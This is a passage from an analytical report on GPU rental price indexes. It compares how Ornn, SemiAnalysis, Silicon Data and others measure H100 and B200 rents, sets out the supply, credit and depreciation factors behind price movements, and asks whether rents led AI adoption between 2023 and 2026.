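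Silicon Data also combines prices from many rental platforms. At the launch of its H100 index, Silicon Data (2025) said it had used 3.5 million price points and adjusted different H100 configurations to a common standard. That total is weak evidence of broad market coverage, since checking 400 listings every hour for a year would produce about as many price points.

Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* says the company's index uses "real trades not scraped offers, not surveys, not estimates". A joint announcement by Ornn and ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, describes the index's prices as live-traded spot prices. Using completed deals avoids asking prices that nobody can get, but the result depends on which deals reach the publisher.

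The newest prices come from Platts, which has long reported prices for oil, gas and other commodities. At the start of December 2026, its parent S&P Global Energy launched 16 daily assessments for the United States. They cover on-demand and interruptible rentals of four Nvidia chips, with each price given both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. The price per million tokens depends on how many tokens the chip is assumed to produce. At $6 an hour, a chip that generates 1,000 tokens a second costs $1.67 per million tokens. If better software doubles the chip's speed, the price per million tokens halves even though the hourly rent stays the same.

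Platts counts only publicly available capacity, mainly virtualized services, in which software divides up the machines. Its launch announcement doesn't explain how it weighs posted prices against completed deals. S&P Global Energy's *Platts Price Assessment Methodologies* gives editorial judgement an important role in Platts surveys in general, particularly in new markets.

None of these publishers states what share of all GPU rentals its prices represent. SemiAnalysis says most of the market consists of contracts of at least six months, so an index of on-demand or other short-term prices probably covers less than half of it by value. The one-year survey comes closer to the main market but misses the four- and five-year deals through which AI labs reserve large clusters. A 50-megawatt deal involves about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the same number as 375 rentals of 64 chips each, and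 the parties negotiate its price privately. SemiAnalysis tries to work out the hourly rates that such deals imply, but it doesn't include them in its one-year index.

A deal missing from an index can still affect the prices in it. If a lab reserves 24,000 chips for five years, fewer remain for everyone else, and short-term rents may rise. But the index measures only the price of the remaining chips, which could be far above or below what the lab is paying.

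### An average can rise when no price does

Suppose an index averages the rates in all listings, and three providers offer the same model of chip. Overnight, customers rent four of the six chips that provider A had listed.

| | Price per hour | Listings on Monday | Listings on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | $2 | 6 | 2 |
| Provider B | $3 | 3 | 3 |
| Provider C | $5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all listings | | $2.60 | $3.00 |

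The average rises by 15% although no provider has changed its price. It would have risen to $2.85 even if all three had cut their prices by 5%. Statisticians call this a composition effect because it comes from a change in the mix of items in the average.

An index that gives each provider equal weight would stay at $3.33 on both days. But if A sold out and dropped off the list, that index would jump to $4.00. SemiAnalysis reuses earlier prices when current ones are missing, partly to prevent such jumps. As a result, its index may for a while include a price that no customer can get.

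A composition effect can reflect a real change in the market. Someone who needs a chip on Tuesday does face higher prices, because most of the cheap ones have gone. The average misleads only if the reader takes it to mean that the rent of a given chip has gone up. But the average would also have risen if the publisher had added an expensive fourth provider to its list, even with no change in the market.

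CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft rulebook that the firm's oversight body has not approved, shows how many choices go into such an average. It excludes hyperscalers and counts each listing equally, but caps each provider at 25% of the weight. The index drops any provider whose average price changes by more than 33% from its last accepted value, and readmits it once its average price is within 30% of the middle of the group. The index could therefore be slow to reflect a real 40% price rise.

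Indexes of completed deals also have composition effects, because the customers who rent this week may want different things from last week's. Silicon Data's token expenditure index, which tracks what AI users pay for tokens, shows the same problem outside GPU rentals. In July 2026 it was almost 20% below its May high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026). The index blends prices with usage, so it could have fallen because labs cut prices or because customers switched to cheaper models. Silicon Data warned against treating it as a price.

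### The H100 in early 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, one SemiAnalysis measure of H100 rental rates rose and another was flat, while a measure from another source reportedly fell.

| | One-year contract | On demand | Hourly composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $1.45–2.00 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.81 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | Sold out | $2.83 |
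| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose about 32% between January and March. Over the same quarter, Ornn's H100 price fell to about 23% below its January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report.

The 23% figure is third-hand, because the Russian article relies on a post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which used Ornn's data. The Russian article reports that H100 rents have risen 54% since 1 January, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, describing the same post, puts the rise at 35%. The Russian article also treats figures of 9% to 143% across the different chips as increases since January, whereas according to Asianet Newsable they show how far rents exceeded a line on which a chip loses its value evenly over six years.

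The 23% fall might have the same problem, but the H100 rent probably still fell. If the line started at the January rent, it would have dropped by about 4% by the end of March, so a rent 23% below the line would be about 26% below its January level. If the line started somewhere else, the true change could be quite different.

If the fall was real, the length of the rental can explain much of the disagreement. A one-year rate reflects expected rents, so it can rise while the hourly rate falls if people expect a later increase. For example, if they expect $1.80 an hour for four months and $2.80 for the next eight, the average over the year is $2.47. Ornn's H100 price did later rise by 63% in a month, as Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that spring.

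The H100 composite barely moved partly because it includes asking prices, which SemiAnalysis says often change only after contract rates have moved. But it also includes contract surveys, so a 32% rise in the one-year rate should have lifted it somewhat. Either the surveys have little weight or other prices in the composite fell.

The fall in Ornn's price during a shortage is harder to explain. SemiAnalysis says that by March it had become nearly impossible to find H100s for any length of time, which should have raised the price of short rentals too. Customers may have already reserved the best clusters under contract, leaving mostly small or less reliable offers to trade by the hour. Ornn's average would then have fallen because the mix of offers got worse, even if prices for comparable offers didn't fall. This fits SemiAnalysis's description of much short-term supply as leftover capacity,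 but nobody has published the individual deals that would confirm it.

An unusually high January price could also exaggerate the fall. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's indexes, says Silicon Data's H100 index rose 10% between December and January. If Ornn's rose as much, a price 23% below January's would still be about 15% below December's, so the high starting point would explain only part of the fall.

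### The B200 in December 2026

By December, the disagreement was about the level of rents. Ornn's $8.92 for a B200 was 35% above SemiAnalysis's $6.62. Earlier figures, including Silicon Data's as reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, make it seem less likely that the gap was a temporary fluke.

| B200, per hour | Ornn | SemiAnalysis composite | Silicon Data |
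|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | – | – | Just under $5 |
| Early March | $2.31 | – | – |
| April | $4.95 | $3.68 | – |
| By early August | – | – | $5.50–5.80 |
| Early December | $8.92 | $6.62 | – |

In April, Ornn's figure was also about 35% above SemiAnalysis's, so both rose by roughly 80% between then and December. The matching rise also makes it less likely that somebody misread SemiAnalysis's price history, where $6.62 also appears as the H100's composite price for the second half of 2023.

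However, whether the indexes agree about the change depends on the starting date. Measured from early March, Ornn's B200 price rose by 286%. It went from $2.31 to $4.95 in only about six weeks, whereas Silicon Data's B200 price rose by roughly 10% to 20% between January and August. In April, a forecaster using Ornn's data would have reported that the price had doubled, while one using Silicon Data's would probably have reported a much smaller rise.

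Some differences in method can't explain why SemiAnalysis's December figure was lower than Ornn's. SemiAnalysis gives extra weight to hyperscalers, which should raise its figure if they charge more than neoclouds, as the $14 price on Amazon's cloud suggests. Its contract surveys didn't cover the B200 when it described its method, so they can't have lowered the figure unless it has since extended them. If Ornn's "spot" deals included cheaper, interruptible rentals, its price should be the lower of the two.

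Slow-moving asking prices are a better candidate. Suppose new customers paid $8.92 in December, but some providers still posted an old price of $5. For the average to be $6.62, those providers would need about 59% of the total weight, which is high but possible if providers rarely update their posted prices. But this delay should produce a larger gap when rents are rising quickly than when they settle, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap was 35% in both April and December.

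The type of customer may also contribute to the gap. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Ornn helps route chips to start-ups willing to pay for short-term contracts. If many of the deals in Ornn's index come from such customers, who may be in a hurry, their prices could stay above the market average for as long as chips are scarce. Nobody outside the two firms can tell how much of the $2.30 gap each cause explains without the individual deals behind Ornn's index and the weights behind SemiAnalysis's.

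### Publishers with an interest in the price

The firms best placed to see private deals are often the ones that arrange them. Ornn publishes its index and also runs an exchange that matches buyers and sellers of computing time, its co-founder Wayne Nelms told theCUBE. SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find chips to rent and sells detailed price data to institutions. When it made its one-year index public, it also said rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, which could encourage customers to sign contracts sooner.

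Silicon Data doesn't broker rentals, according to Newcomer. WatersTechnology's *New GPU indexes to provide transparency into AI compute* reports that its backers include the trading firms DRW and Jump Trading. Trading firms may profit if a market develops in contracts tied to Silicon Data's prices. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, announced plans for such contracts in August. a16z, which publicized the strong rise in Ornn's prices in October, also has a financial interest in Ornn, because its crypto arm led the company's $33 million seed round.

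None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted an index. A broker whose published prices were obviously wrong would soon lose its customers' trust. Without brokers, there would also be much less information about completed deals. But when two indexes disagree, it helps to know which publisher gains from a higher or more volatile price.

Outsiders may also have reason to influence an index, particularly when money depends on its value. Semafor reports that Polymarket, a prediction market, already uses Silicon Data's prices to settle bets. Under the draft CF Benchmarks rules, a provider with average prices and the maximum 25% weight could lift the index by 7.5% by raising its asking price 30%, which is within the 33% limit, even if nobody rented at the new price.

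### Questions to ask of a chart of GPU rents

- Which chip does it show, and does the line switch to a newer model partway through?
- Is the price for on-demand, interruptible or contract use, and how long is the contract?
- Do the prices come from posted lists, survey answers or completed deals? If they are posted prices, could a customer actually rent at them?
- Which providers does the index include, how much weight does each have, and did the list change during the period shown?
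- How many chips does a typical rental involve, and does the price include a fast network between them?
- What is the starting point? A percentage change may refer to a single day in January, a monthly average or an assumed path of depreciation.
- Does another publisher's index show the same direction and roughly the same size of change?
- Who published the chart, and does that firm also broker, trade or invest in computing time?

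## What makes GPU rental rates rise and fall?

Even an index that recorded every deal correctly wouldn't show why rental rates had changed. How to interpret a change depends largely on how long chip supply has had to respond.

### The short run

Over a few weeks, the number of working GPUs hardly changes, even if rents halve or double. Owners have already paid for their GPUs, so they do better renting one out cheaply than leaving it idle, as long as the rent exceeds the running costs. They also can't add many more in that time. Most short-run changes in rent therefore come from changes in demand.

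When supply is fixed, a small change in demand can move rents a lot. Suppose the price elasticity of demand for chip time is 0.5, so customers want about 0.5% less of it for each 1% rise in rent. If new uses for AI add 10% to the amount customers want at any given rent, the rent has to rise by 21% to bring that amount back down to the supply. If demand stays the same and the supply of chips grows by 10%, the rent falls by 17%.

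SemiAnalysis argued in spring 2026 that GPU rental rates could rise a lot before customers cut back, because AI tools might return five to ten times what they cost. Its evidence for such returns was mostly its own staff's experience.

Sometimes even a high offer doesn't get a customer a server. In early September 2026, a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental, according to SMM, the Shanghai price publisher. Others were paying 85,000 yuan around that time, about 15,000 yuan less, but no servers were free. An index of completed deals would not include this offer.

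### The long run

High rents encourage companies to build more data centres, but supply grows much more slowly than demand, which can jump within days of a product launch. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) roughly estimates that expanding a chip factory takes 24 months and building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months. New power infrastructure also takes years.

Once supply catches up with demand, competition should push rents towards the cost of owning a new chip. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that this cost, for a given amount of computing at a standard numerical precision, falls by about 30% a year. If rents fell at the same rate, a chip that earns $3 an hour today would earn about $1.03 in three years.

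Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reports that H100 rental rates fell from more than $8 an hour at the peak to $2.10 in December 2025. SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 rate then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected newer chips to push rates down further. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

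Rents can stay far above costs while supply catches up. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) found that a year's on-demand rent for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips exceeded the rack's purchase price (about $3 million) and a year's running costs combined. To cover the purchase price alone in a year, each chip would have to earn $4.76 an hour around the clock. Few owners can keep every chip rented at the full on-demand rate, so the payback period is probably longer than these rents imply. Even so, a profit of that size should attract many new competitors unless they can't get chips or electricity.

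### Power shortages, hoarding and newer chips

Power shortages delay new data centres, which raises rental rates for chips that already have electricity. Local bans on construction can have the same effect. Goldman Sachs estimates that such bans could affect 45% of planned US capacity, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

But a power shortage can also lead data centre owners to remove old chips that still work. Suppose an old chip uses 1 kilowatt and rents for $2 an hour, while a new one uses 2 kilowatts and rents for $6. If the site has no spare power, replacing two old chips with one new chip raises the owner's income from $4 to $6 an hour. The old chips then earn nothing unless they can run at another site.

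Customers can raise GPU rental rates by holding on to chips. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand chips refused to give them back in early 2026, and that AI labs renewed their leases on older clusters. Suppose existing customers normally keep 900 of a market's 1,000 chips, leaving 100 for new customers. If existing customers keep 50 more, the supply available to new customers halves.

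GPU rental rates can rise because customers are using more GPUs, or because they are holding on to idle ones for fear of not finding any later. In the second case, rates rise without any increase in computing. Outsiders usually can't tell which is happening.

Hoarding can also end suddenly. On 30 November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to NOWnews' summary of the report, *AI算力市場變天？*, 59% of participants at one GPU contract trading event wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some AI companies were trying to offload capacity they had already agreed to rent. People at a trading event aren't a representative sample of the market, but those companies had evidently reserved more than they now wanted.

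Newer chips usually lower the rent of older ones because customers can switch. One Chinese customer in SMM's report wanted 16 H100 servers but would have accepted 10 servers with the newer H200 instead. If other customers would accept the same trade, each new H200 server could replace 1.6 H100 servers.

The prospect of new chips can lower rental rates for future delivery while current rates stay high. Late in 2026, SpaceX sought a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease. It offered them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, while Ornn's price for current deals was $6.53, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Commodity traders use the term backwardation when prices are lower for later delivery than for immediate delivery. A bulk discount may explain part of the gap between SpaceX's price and Ornn's.

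AI models designed for the newest chips can also widen the gap in rent between new and old chips. But the gap in dollars also tends to grow when all rents rise. Tunguz noted in April 2026 that a B200 cost $1.80 an hour more than an H200, and took the widening gap as a sign that older chips were losing value. The B200 then cost about $4.95 an hour, 57% more than the H200. By late 2026 the gap had grown to about $2.39 an hour, but the B200 cost only 37% more.

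### The rent an owner needs

An owner breaks even when the rent covers financing, the chip's loss of value and running costs:

break-even rent = (P × (f + d) + c)/(8,760 × u)

P is the installed price, f the yearly financing rate, d the yearly depreciation rate and c the yearly running costs. A year has 8,760 hours, and u is the share of them for which a customer rents the chip.

In hypothetical example 3, an owner buys a chip for $40,000. Each year, financing costs 10% of the purchase price, the chip loses 20% of that price in value, and running costs are $3,000. The yearly cost is therefore $40,000 × 0.30 + $3,000 = $15,000. If customers rent the chip 80% of the time, or 7,008 hours a year, the owner must charge $2.14 an hour to cover that cost. If financing costs 18% instead, the yearly cost rises to $18,200 and the owner must charge $2.60 an hour.

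The formula applies interest to the full price, so it gives the break-even rent for the first year. If the owner made equal yearly payments over five years and the chip then had no resale value, the break-even rent would be $1.93 at 10% interest and $2.25 at 18%.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar formula but leaves out financing, which accounts for $0.57 of the $2.14 break-even rent in the example. Electricity matters less than financing. If the chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, cooling and other overheads add 40%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents, electricity costs about $0.21 per rented hour. Doubling its price would raise the break-even rent by only 10%. A power shortage therefore affects rents mainly by limiting how many chips can run.

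The purchase price matters much more. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026, server makers raised prices by more than they needed to cover the rising cost of memory chips, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. A 25% rise in the purchase price would lift the example's break-even rent to $2.57, almost as large an increase as the one from higher financing costs.

### When does dearer credit raise rents?

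Borrowing costs for AI data centres changed a lot in 2026. In June, the developer Applied Digital borrowed at 7% for a data centre that CoreWeave would use (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). During the credit squeeze that autumn, the yield on some of CoreWeave's own bonds reached about 16.7% (The Business Times, *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*).

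Higher borrowing costs don't raise rental rates for chips that are already running. If the market rate is $2 an hour, an owner who now needs $2.60 is still better off accepting $2 than leaving the chip idle, because running costs are only $0.43 per rented hour. Even if the owner goes bankrupt, lenders can take over the chip and keep renting it out.

More expensive financing can raise rents later by preventing new supply. Suppose the market rent is $2.20 per GPU-hour, just high enough for investors to buy new chips with 10% financing. At 18%, they stop buying. As old chips go out of service, rents rise even if demand hasn't grown, until they reach $2.60 and new chips are worth buying again. Contract rates may rise earlier if customers see the shortage coming.

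This won't happen if rents are already high enough to cover the more expensive credit. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour by one measure, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rent, an owner with the example's costs would still make a small profit with financing at 18%. If chip factories or power companies limit supply, investors will keep buying every chip they can install. A hyperscaler with cheaper financing might also buy the chips a neocloud can no longer afford.

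Tighter credit is likely to affect data centres far from completion most. In October 2026, a credit strategist quoted in KSL's *Private credit roundup* said investors favoured data centres close to completion and wanted more compensation for funding the rest. Any resulting chip shortage might therefore take a year or more to appear. Meanwhile, more expensive credit could lower rental rates if AI labs also struggle to raise money and rent fewer chips.

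A tenant with strong credit can negotiate a lower rent on a long contract because the contract helps the GPU owner borrow at a lower rate. In the example, cutting the financing rate from 18% to 10% saves the owner 46 cents an hour. CoreWeave could seek a loan at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate because a contract with Meta backed the loan.

### What a customer can afford to pay

For a company that sells access to AI models, the most it can pay for a chip depends on what the chip earns:

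revenue per GPU-hour = tokens per hour × token price

*Hypothetical example 4. Rents can rise when token prices fall.* A company rents a chip that generates 2 million tokens an hour. It sells the tokens at $2 per million, so it earns $4 an hour. Output then triples to 6 million tokens an hour and the token price halves to $1 per million, so the company earns $6 an hour. If its other costs are $1 an hour, the highest rent it can afford rises from $3 to $5 an hour.

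In Xing's model, output can triple without any single dramatic advance because improvements in hardware and software multiply. For example, a chip that is 1.5 times as fast, running software that is twice as efficient, produces three times the output.

Nvidia reported in November 2026 that token prices were falling while GPU rents were rising. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Yet customers renewing long leases on H100 and H200 GPUs paid up to twice their original rate, and rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction.

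After a 60% fall in the token price, a chip has to generate 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Better software may have provided much of that increase, but customers may also have accepted lower profits. Nvidia has an interest in showing that its chips hold their value. Its phrase "up to twice" also describes the largest increases rather than the average.

Xing had expected shortages of computing capacity to push token prices up. That could still happen if demand grows faster than efficiency, but Kress's figures suggest that it hadn't by November.

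Better software raises revenue per chip for the first company to use it. Once its rivals have it too, the companies compete by cutting prices. In the example, if the token price fell by two-thirds instead of half, revenue per GPU-hour wouldn't change, and if the price fell by three-quarters, revenue would drop by 25%. Better software therefore raises rental rates only if demand for tokens grows by more than output per chip, which is the Jevons effect.

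This formula doesn't apply to every customer. A lab that trains a new model gets no token revenue from it until later, and Meta uses much of its computing to improve its advertising and apps. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argues that such a company may sensibly pay high rents today even if it expects them to fall, because it could lose more by waiting than it would save on rent.

### The dispute over how long chips last

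The break-even rent depends heavily on how quickly a chip loses its value. With 10% financing and the example's other costs, an owner breaks even at $1.95 an hour if the chip loses its value evenly over six years and at $2.90 if it does so over three.

The dispute began with company accounts. Many large technology companies raised their estimates of how long their servers would last between 2020 and 2024, but in 2025 Amazon lowered its estimate for some servers while Meta raised its own again, according to The National Law Review. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued that companies replace AI chips after two or three years. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reports. Nvidia replied that its customers based their estimates of four to six years on experience.

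DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes an estimate that depreciating chips over three years would cut the combined value of five large technology companies by $780 billion. The estimate assumes that investors would keep paying the same multiple of reported profit. But a change in accounting doesn't alter the cash that chips earn, so investors who already expected chips to have short lives would have little reason to sell.

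Chips can last a long time. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* says Microsoft's Azure cloud ran some older chips for seven to nine years after their launch. But whether they still earn enough matters more. SiliconANGLE expects owners to move ageing chips to less demanding work, first answering users' requests and later running jobs that aren't urgent. Alpine Macro, a research firm cited by Fortune, says better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

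Princeton CITP doubts that there will be enough buyers for all this older capacity when Nvidia releases better chips almost every year. In December 2025, it argued that rents of $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100 left only a small margin over running costs. That seems too pessimistic, because an A100 rented 80% of the time at $1.35 an hour earns about $9,500 a year, roughly three times the running costs in the example.

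Rents then rose. By October 2026, even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, cost more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable. This is good evidence that chips can remain worth running after three years, and sometimes after six. Lambda, a neocloud, still rents out chips that it has fully written off in its accounts.

It is much weaker evidence that chips bought in 2026 will last as long. MBI Deep Dives notes that old chips would have earned much less in 2026 without the demand from coding tools such as Claude Code. In the next few years, there may be no comparable product, or there may be far more new chips. Even at $2.74 an hour, an H100 earned only about a third of its peak rent.

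Resale prices are also less encouraging than rents. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that the price of one version of the A100 had fallen from $12,000 at launch to $1,900 by March 2026. At the December rent of $1.35 an hour, a chip would earn $1,900 in about two months. The rented chip may be a better version, and the rent also pays for a server, a network and staff. But such a large gap suggests that customers were paying partly for data-centre space with electricity, which a second-hand chip doesn't include. A high rent for an old chip may therefore reflect a shortage of that space more than the chip's value.

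The A100's resale price fell by about 27% a year on average, close to the 30% yearly fall in the cost of new computing. A chip that loses 30% of its remaining value each year keeps 34% of its original value after three years, whereas accounts that spread the loss evenly over six years would still show 50%. Depreciation also differed by 30% to 45% between customers using identical chips, according to data cited by MBI Deep Dives.

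### What each cause says about AI

Many of the things that change GPU rental rates have little to do with AI capability or adoption. Even a rule about who may rent chips can change rates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes one such rule, a limit on renting to Chinese companies that Nvidia reportedly imposed on its partners in late 2026.

| Cause | Effect on rents | News about capability, adoption or neither? |
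|---|---|---|
| People and companies use AI more | Up | Adoption |
| A better model makes new tasks worthwhile | Up, if people use it | Capability, and adoption once use grows |
| Labs rent more chips for training | Up | Neither yet, though better models may follow |
| Software gets more tokens from each chip | Up if demand for tokens grows by more than output per chip, otherwise down | Neither by itself |
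| Newer chips arrive in large numbers | Down, especially for older chips | Neither |
| Power or construction delays hold up new data centres | Up | Neither |
| Tenants keep chips they aren't using | Up, then down when they release them | Neither |
| Chip owners face dearer credit or servers | Little change at first; up later if this prevents supply the market needs | Neither |
| AI labs find it harder to raise money | Down | Neither at first, though progress may slow later |
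| Export rules limit who may rent | Up for customers shut out, down for others if capacity becomes free | Neither |
| Customers cut back their use of AI | Down | Adoption |

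## Have market prices led or followed AI progress and use since 2023?

H100 rents have had only two major turns since the start of 2023, a peak that year and a low in October 2025. That is too few to show whether rents regularly turn before AI capability or adoption, and whether the low came before or after the surge in AI revenue depends on the index. Many causes can move GPU rents, but if rents or share prices regularly turned a few months early, they would be useful even to a forecaster who couldn't explain why.

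### The figures side by side

The one-year rents below are midpoints of the ranges SemiAnalysis publishes for H100 contracts. The hourly rents until March 2026 are SemiAnalysis's composite. The May figure is Silicon Data's price, as quoted in *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, and the August figure comes from market data that Digital Citizen reported. Rents are in dollars per GPU-hour and run rates in billions of dollars.

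| Period | H100, one-year | H100, hourly | Nvidia share | Best ECI score | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half 2023 | 3.05 | – | $42 | 126.2 | – | – |
| Second half 2023 | 2.98 | 6.62 | $50 | 126.2 | – | 0.09 (January 2024) |
| Q1 2024 | 2.80 | 5.78 | $90 | 126.5 | – | – |
| Q2 2024 | 2.35 | 4.77 | $124 | 130.0 | – | – |
| Q3 2024 | 2.30 | 4.44 | $121 | 136.6 | – | – |
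| Q4 2024 | 2.00 | 3.91 | $134 | 142.7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Q1 2025 | 1.95 | 3.60 | $108 | 144.6 | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 1.95 | 3.34 | $158 | 147.5 | – | 4 (July) |
| September 2025 | 1.75 | 2.90 | $187 | 150.0 | 13 (August) | 5 (August) |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | 2.84 | $202 | 150.3 | – | nearly 7 |
| December 2025 | 1.73 | 2.81 | $187 | 155.1 | – | about 9 |
| February 2026 | 2.08 | 2.83 | – | 156.2 | – | 14 |
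| March 2026 | 2.35 | 2.80 | about $176 (early April) | 158.6 | – | 19 |
| April 2026 | 2.40 | – | – | 161.7 | – | over 30 |
| May 2026 | – | 2.64 | – | 161.7 | – | over 47 |
| August 2026 | – | nearly 3 | – | 162.5 | over 40 | over 65 |
| September 2026 | – | – | about $228 | 162.5 | about 50 | – |

The Nvidia figures are closing share prices at the end of each period, adjusted for the ten-for-one split of June 2024. The last two are estimates. Parameter, a financial news site, put the average analyst target of $273.57 about 55% above the share price in early April 2026, which implies a price near $176. The September estimate is based on Asianet Newsable's report that the shares stood at $210.96 on 23 October after falling 7.6% that month.

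The ECI column gives the highest score of any model released by the end of the period. It uses data Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, so it leaves out GPT-6.

The revenue columns have gaps because labs disclose run rates irregularly, often when they are raising money. Most of Anthropic's 2026 figures come from company statements collected by Willison (2026), and the earliest from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. OpenAI's 2024 figure comes from Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025), and its August 2025 figure from Inc. Russia. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had overtaken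 OpenAI by August 2026, although Fortune (2026) warns that the two labs may calculate their run rates differently.

A single large bill can distort a run rate. Willison cites a consultant's claim that one client spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month after failing to set usage limits. Multiplied by 12, that bill would add $6 billion to the run rate. But Anthropic's booked revenue, which the research firm Sacra takes from the listing documents, fits its run rates well. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, an annual rate of $18.9 billion, which is between the run rates at the start and end of the quarter. Revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, an annual rate of $46 billion, which is close to the run rate in May.

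### The 2023 shortage

AI capability advanced before prices peaked in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, just as the first H100s were arriving, and start-ups rushed to train rivals to it. Cheah (2024), whose company runs open-weight models for customers, reports in *$2 H100s* that H100 rents began at about $4.70 an hour and rose above $8. Nvidia's shares nearly tripled in the first half of the year. The hourly rent composite in the table starts only in the second half, so it can't show whether shares or rents rose first.

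SemiAnalysis's one-year rate hardly moved during the shortage. It was about $3 in both halves of 2023, while the hourly composite was more than twice as high in the second half. Cheah reports that providers were asking over $4 for contracts of three to five years, often with at least half paid upfront, so SemiAnalysis's survey may have missed the most desperate buyers.

People in the market expected high rents to last. Owners thought they would earn back the price of an H100 in less than 18 months, and Nvidia projected rents of $4 an hour for four years in its marketing. Yet little revenue from AI users supported those rents. Anthropic's annualized revenue was only $87 million in January 2024. No model beat GPT-4's ECI score until the end of February, when Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points.

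The shortage may still have preceded capability gains, because chips that labs rented in 2023 could have trained the much better models of 2024. But Cheah argues that many of the bidders were small and medium-sized labs that later gave up on training models from scratch. The largest labs were moving to their own data centres. The peak in rents therefore reflected start-ups' fundraising at least as much as the best labs' upcoming advances.

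### Rents fell while AI improved faster

GPU rental rates fell between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, while AI capability and adoption rose sharply. The hourly composite fell by 57% and the one-year rate by 43%, while the best ECI score rose by 24 points. Anthropic's run rate grew roughly 80-fold between January 2024 and October 2025.

Epoch AI finds that AI progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. But GPU rental rates kept falling for another year after those releases.

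In October 2024, a month after those models came out, Cheah published an article announcing that the "GPU rental bubble" had burst. Cheah attributed the fall mostly to supply. Delayed shipments had arrived, and start-ups were subletting chips they had reserved but no longer needed. Demand had also fallen in one part of the market, because companies could adapt an open-weight model on a few servers instead of training their own on dozens. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still needed 16 or more connected H100 servers for training, and that there were more clusters of that size than teams to use them.

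Cheah advised readers not to buy new H100s. By his calculation, a buyer had to charge at least $2.85 an hour to beat the stock market and would lose money below $1.65, assuming customers rented the chip all the time and the rent gradually halved over five years. One-year contracts averaged $2 or less throughout 2025, so the advice held up for at least a year.

He expected cheap H100s to speed up the adoption of open-weight models, and did not conclude that people would use AI less. SemiAnalysis later named the rapid adoption of such models as one of the first signs that demand for chips was recovering in late 2025. If he was right, low rents came before adoption and helped cause it, so a forecaster would have needed to treat falling rents as a sign that use would grow. The only evidence for this is that the two accounts are consistent, and better models could also explain the growth.

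### Did rents turn before adoption in October 2025?

When SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 rental rate was at its low of $1.70, most observers still expected rents to keep falling. On 21 October 2025, *Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025) compared AI chips with Bitcoin mining machines, which were estimated to stay profitable for about 16 months although their owners depreciated them over five years. The rental rate then rose by 38%, to $2.35 in March 2026.

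The argument that GPU rents led adoption is that someone who noticed them stop falling in October would have been months ahead of the boom. Anthropic's revenue run rate was nearly $7 billion that month, about $9 billion at the end of December and over $30 billion on 6 April.

But the low was hard to see at the time, because the midpoint rose by less than three cents between October and December, in a range about 50 cents wide. Rental rates didn't clearly start to climb until the new year, just as Anthropic's growth sped up.

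| | Anthropic's run rate, growth per month | One-year H100 rate, total change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October to end of December 2025 | about 10% | +1% |
| End of December to mid-February 2026 | about 37% | +20% |
| Mid-February to early April 2026 | about 55% | +16% |

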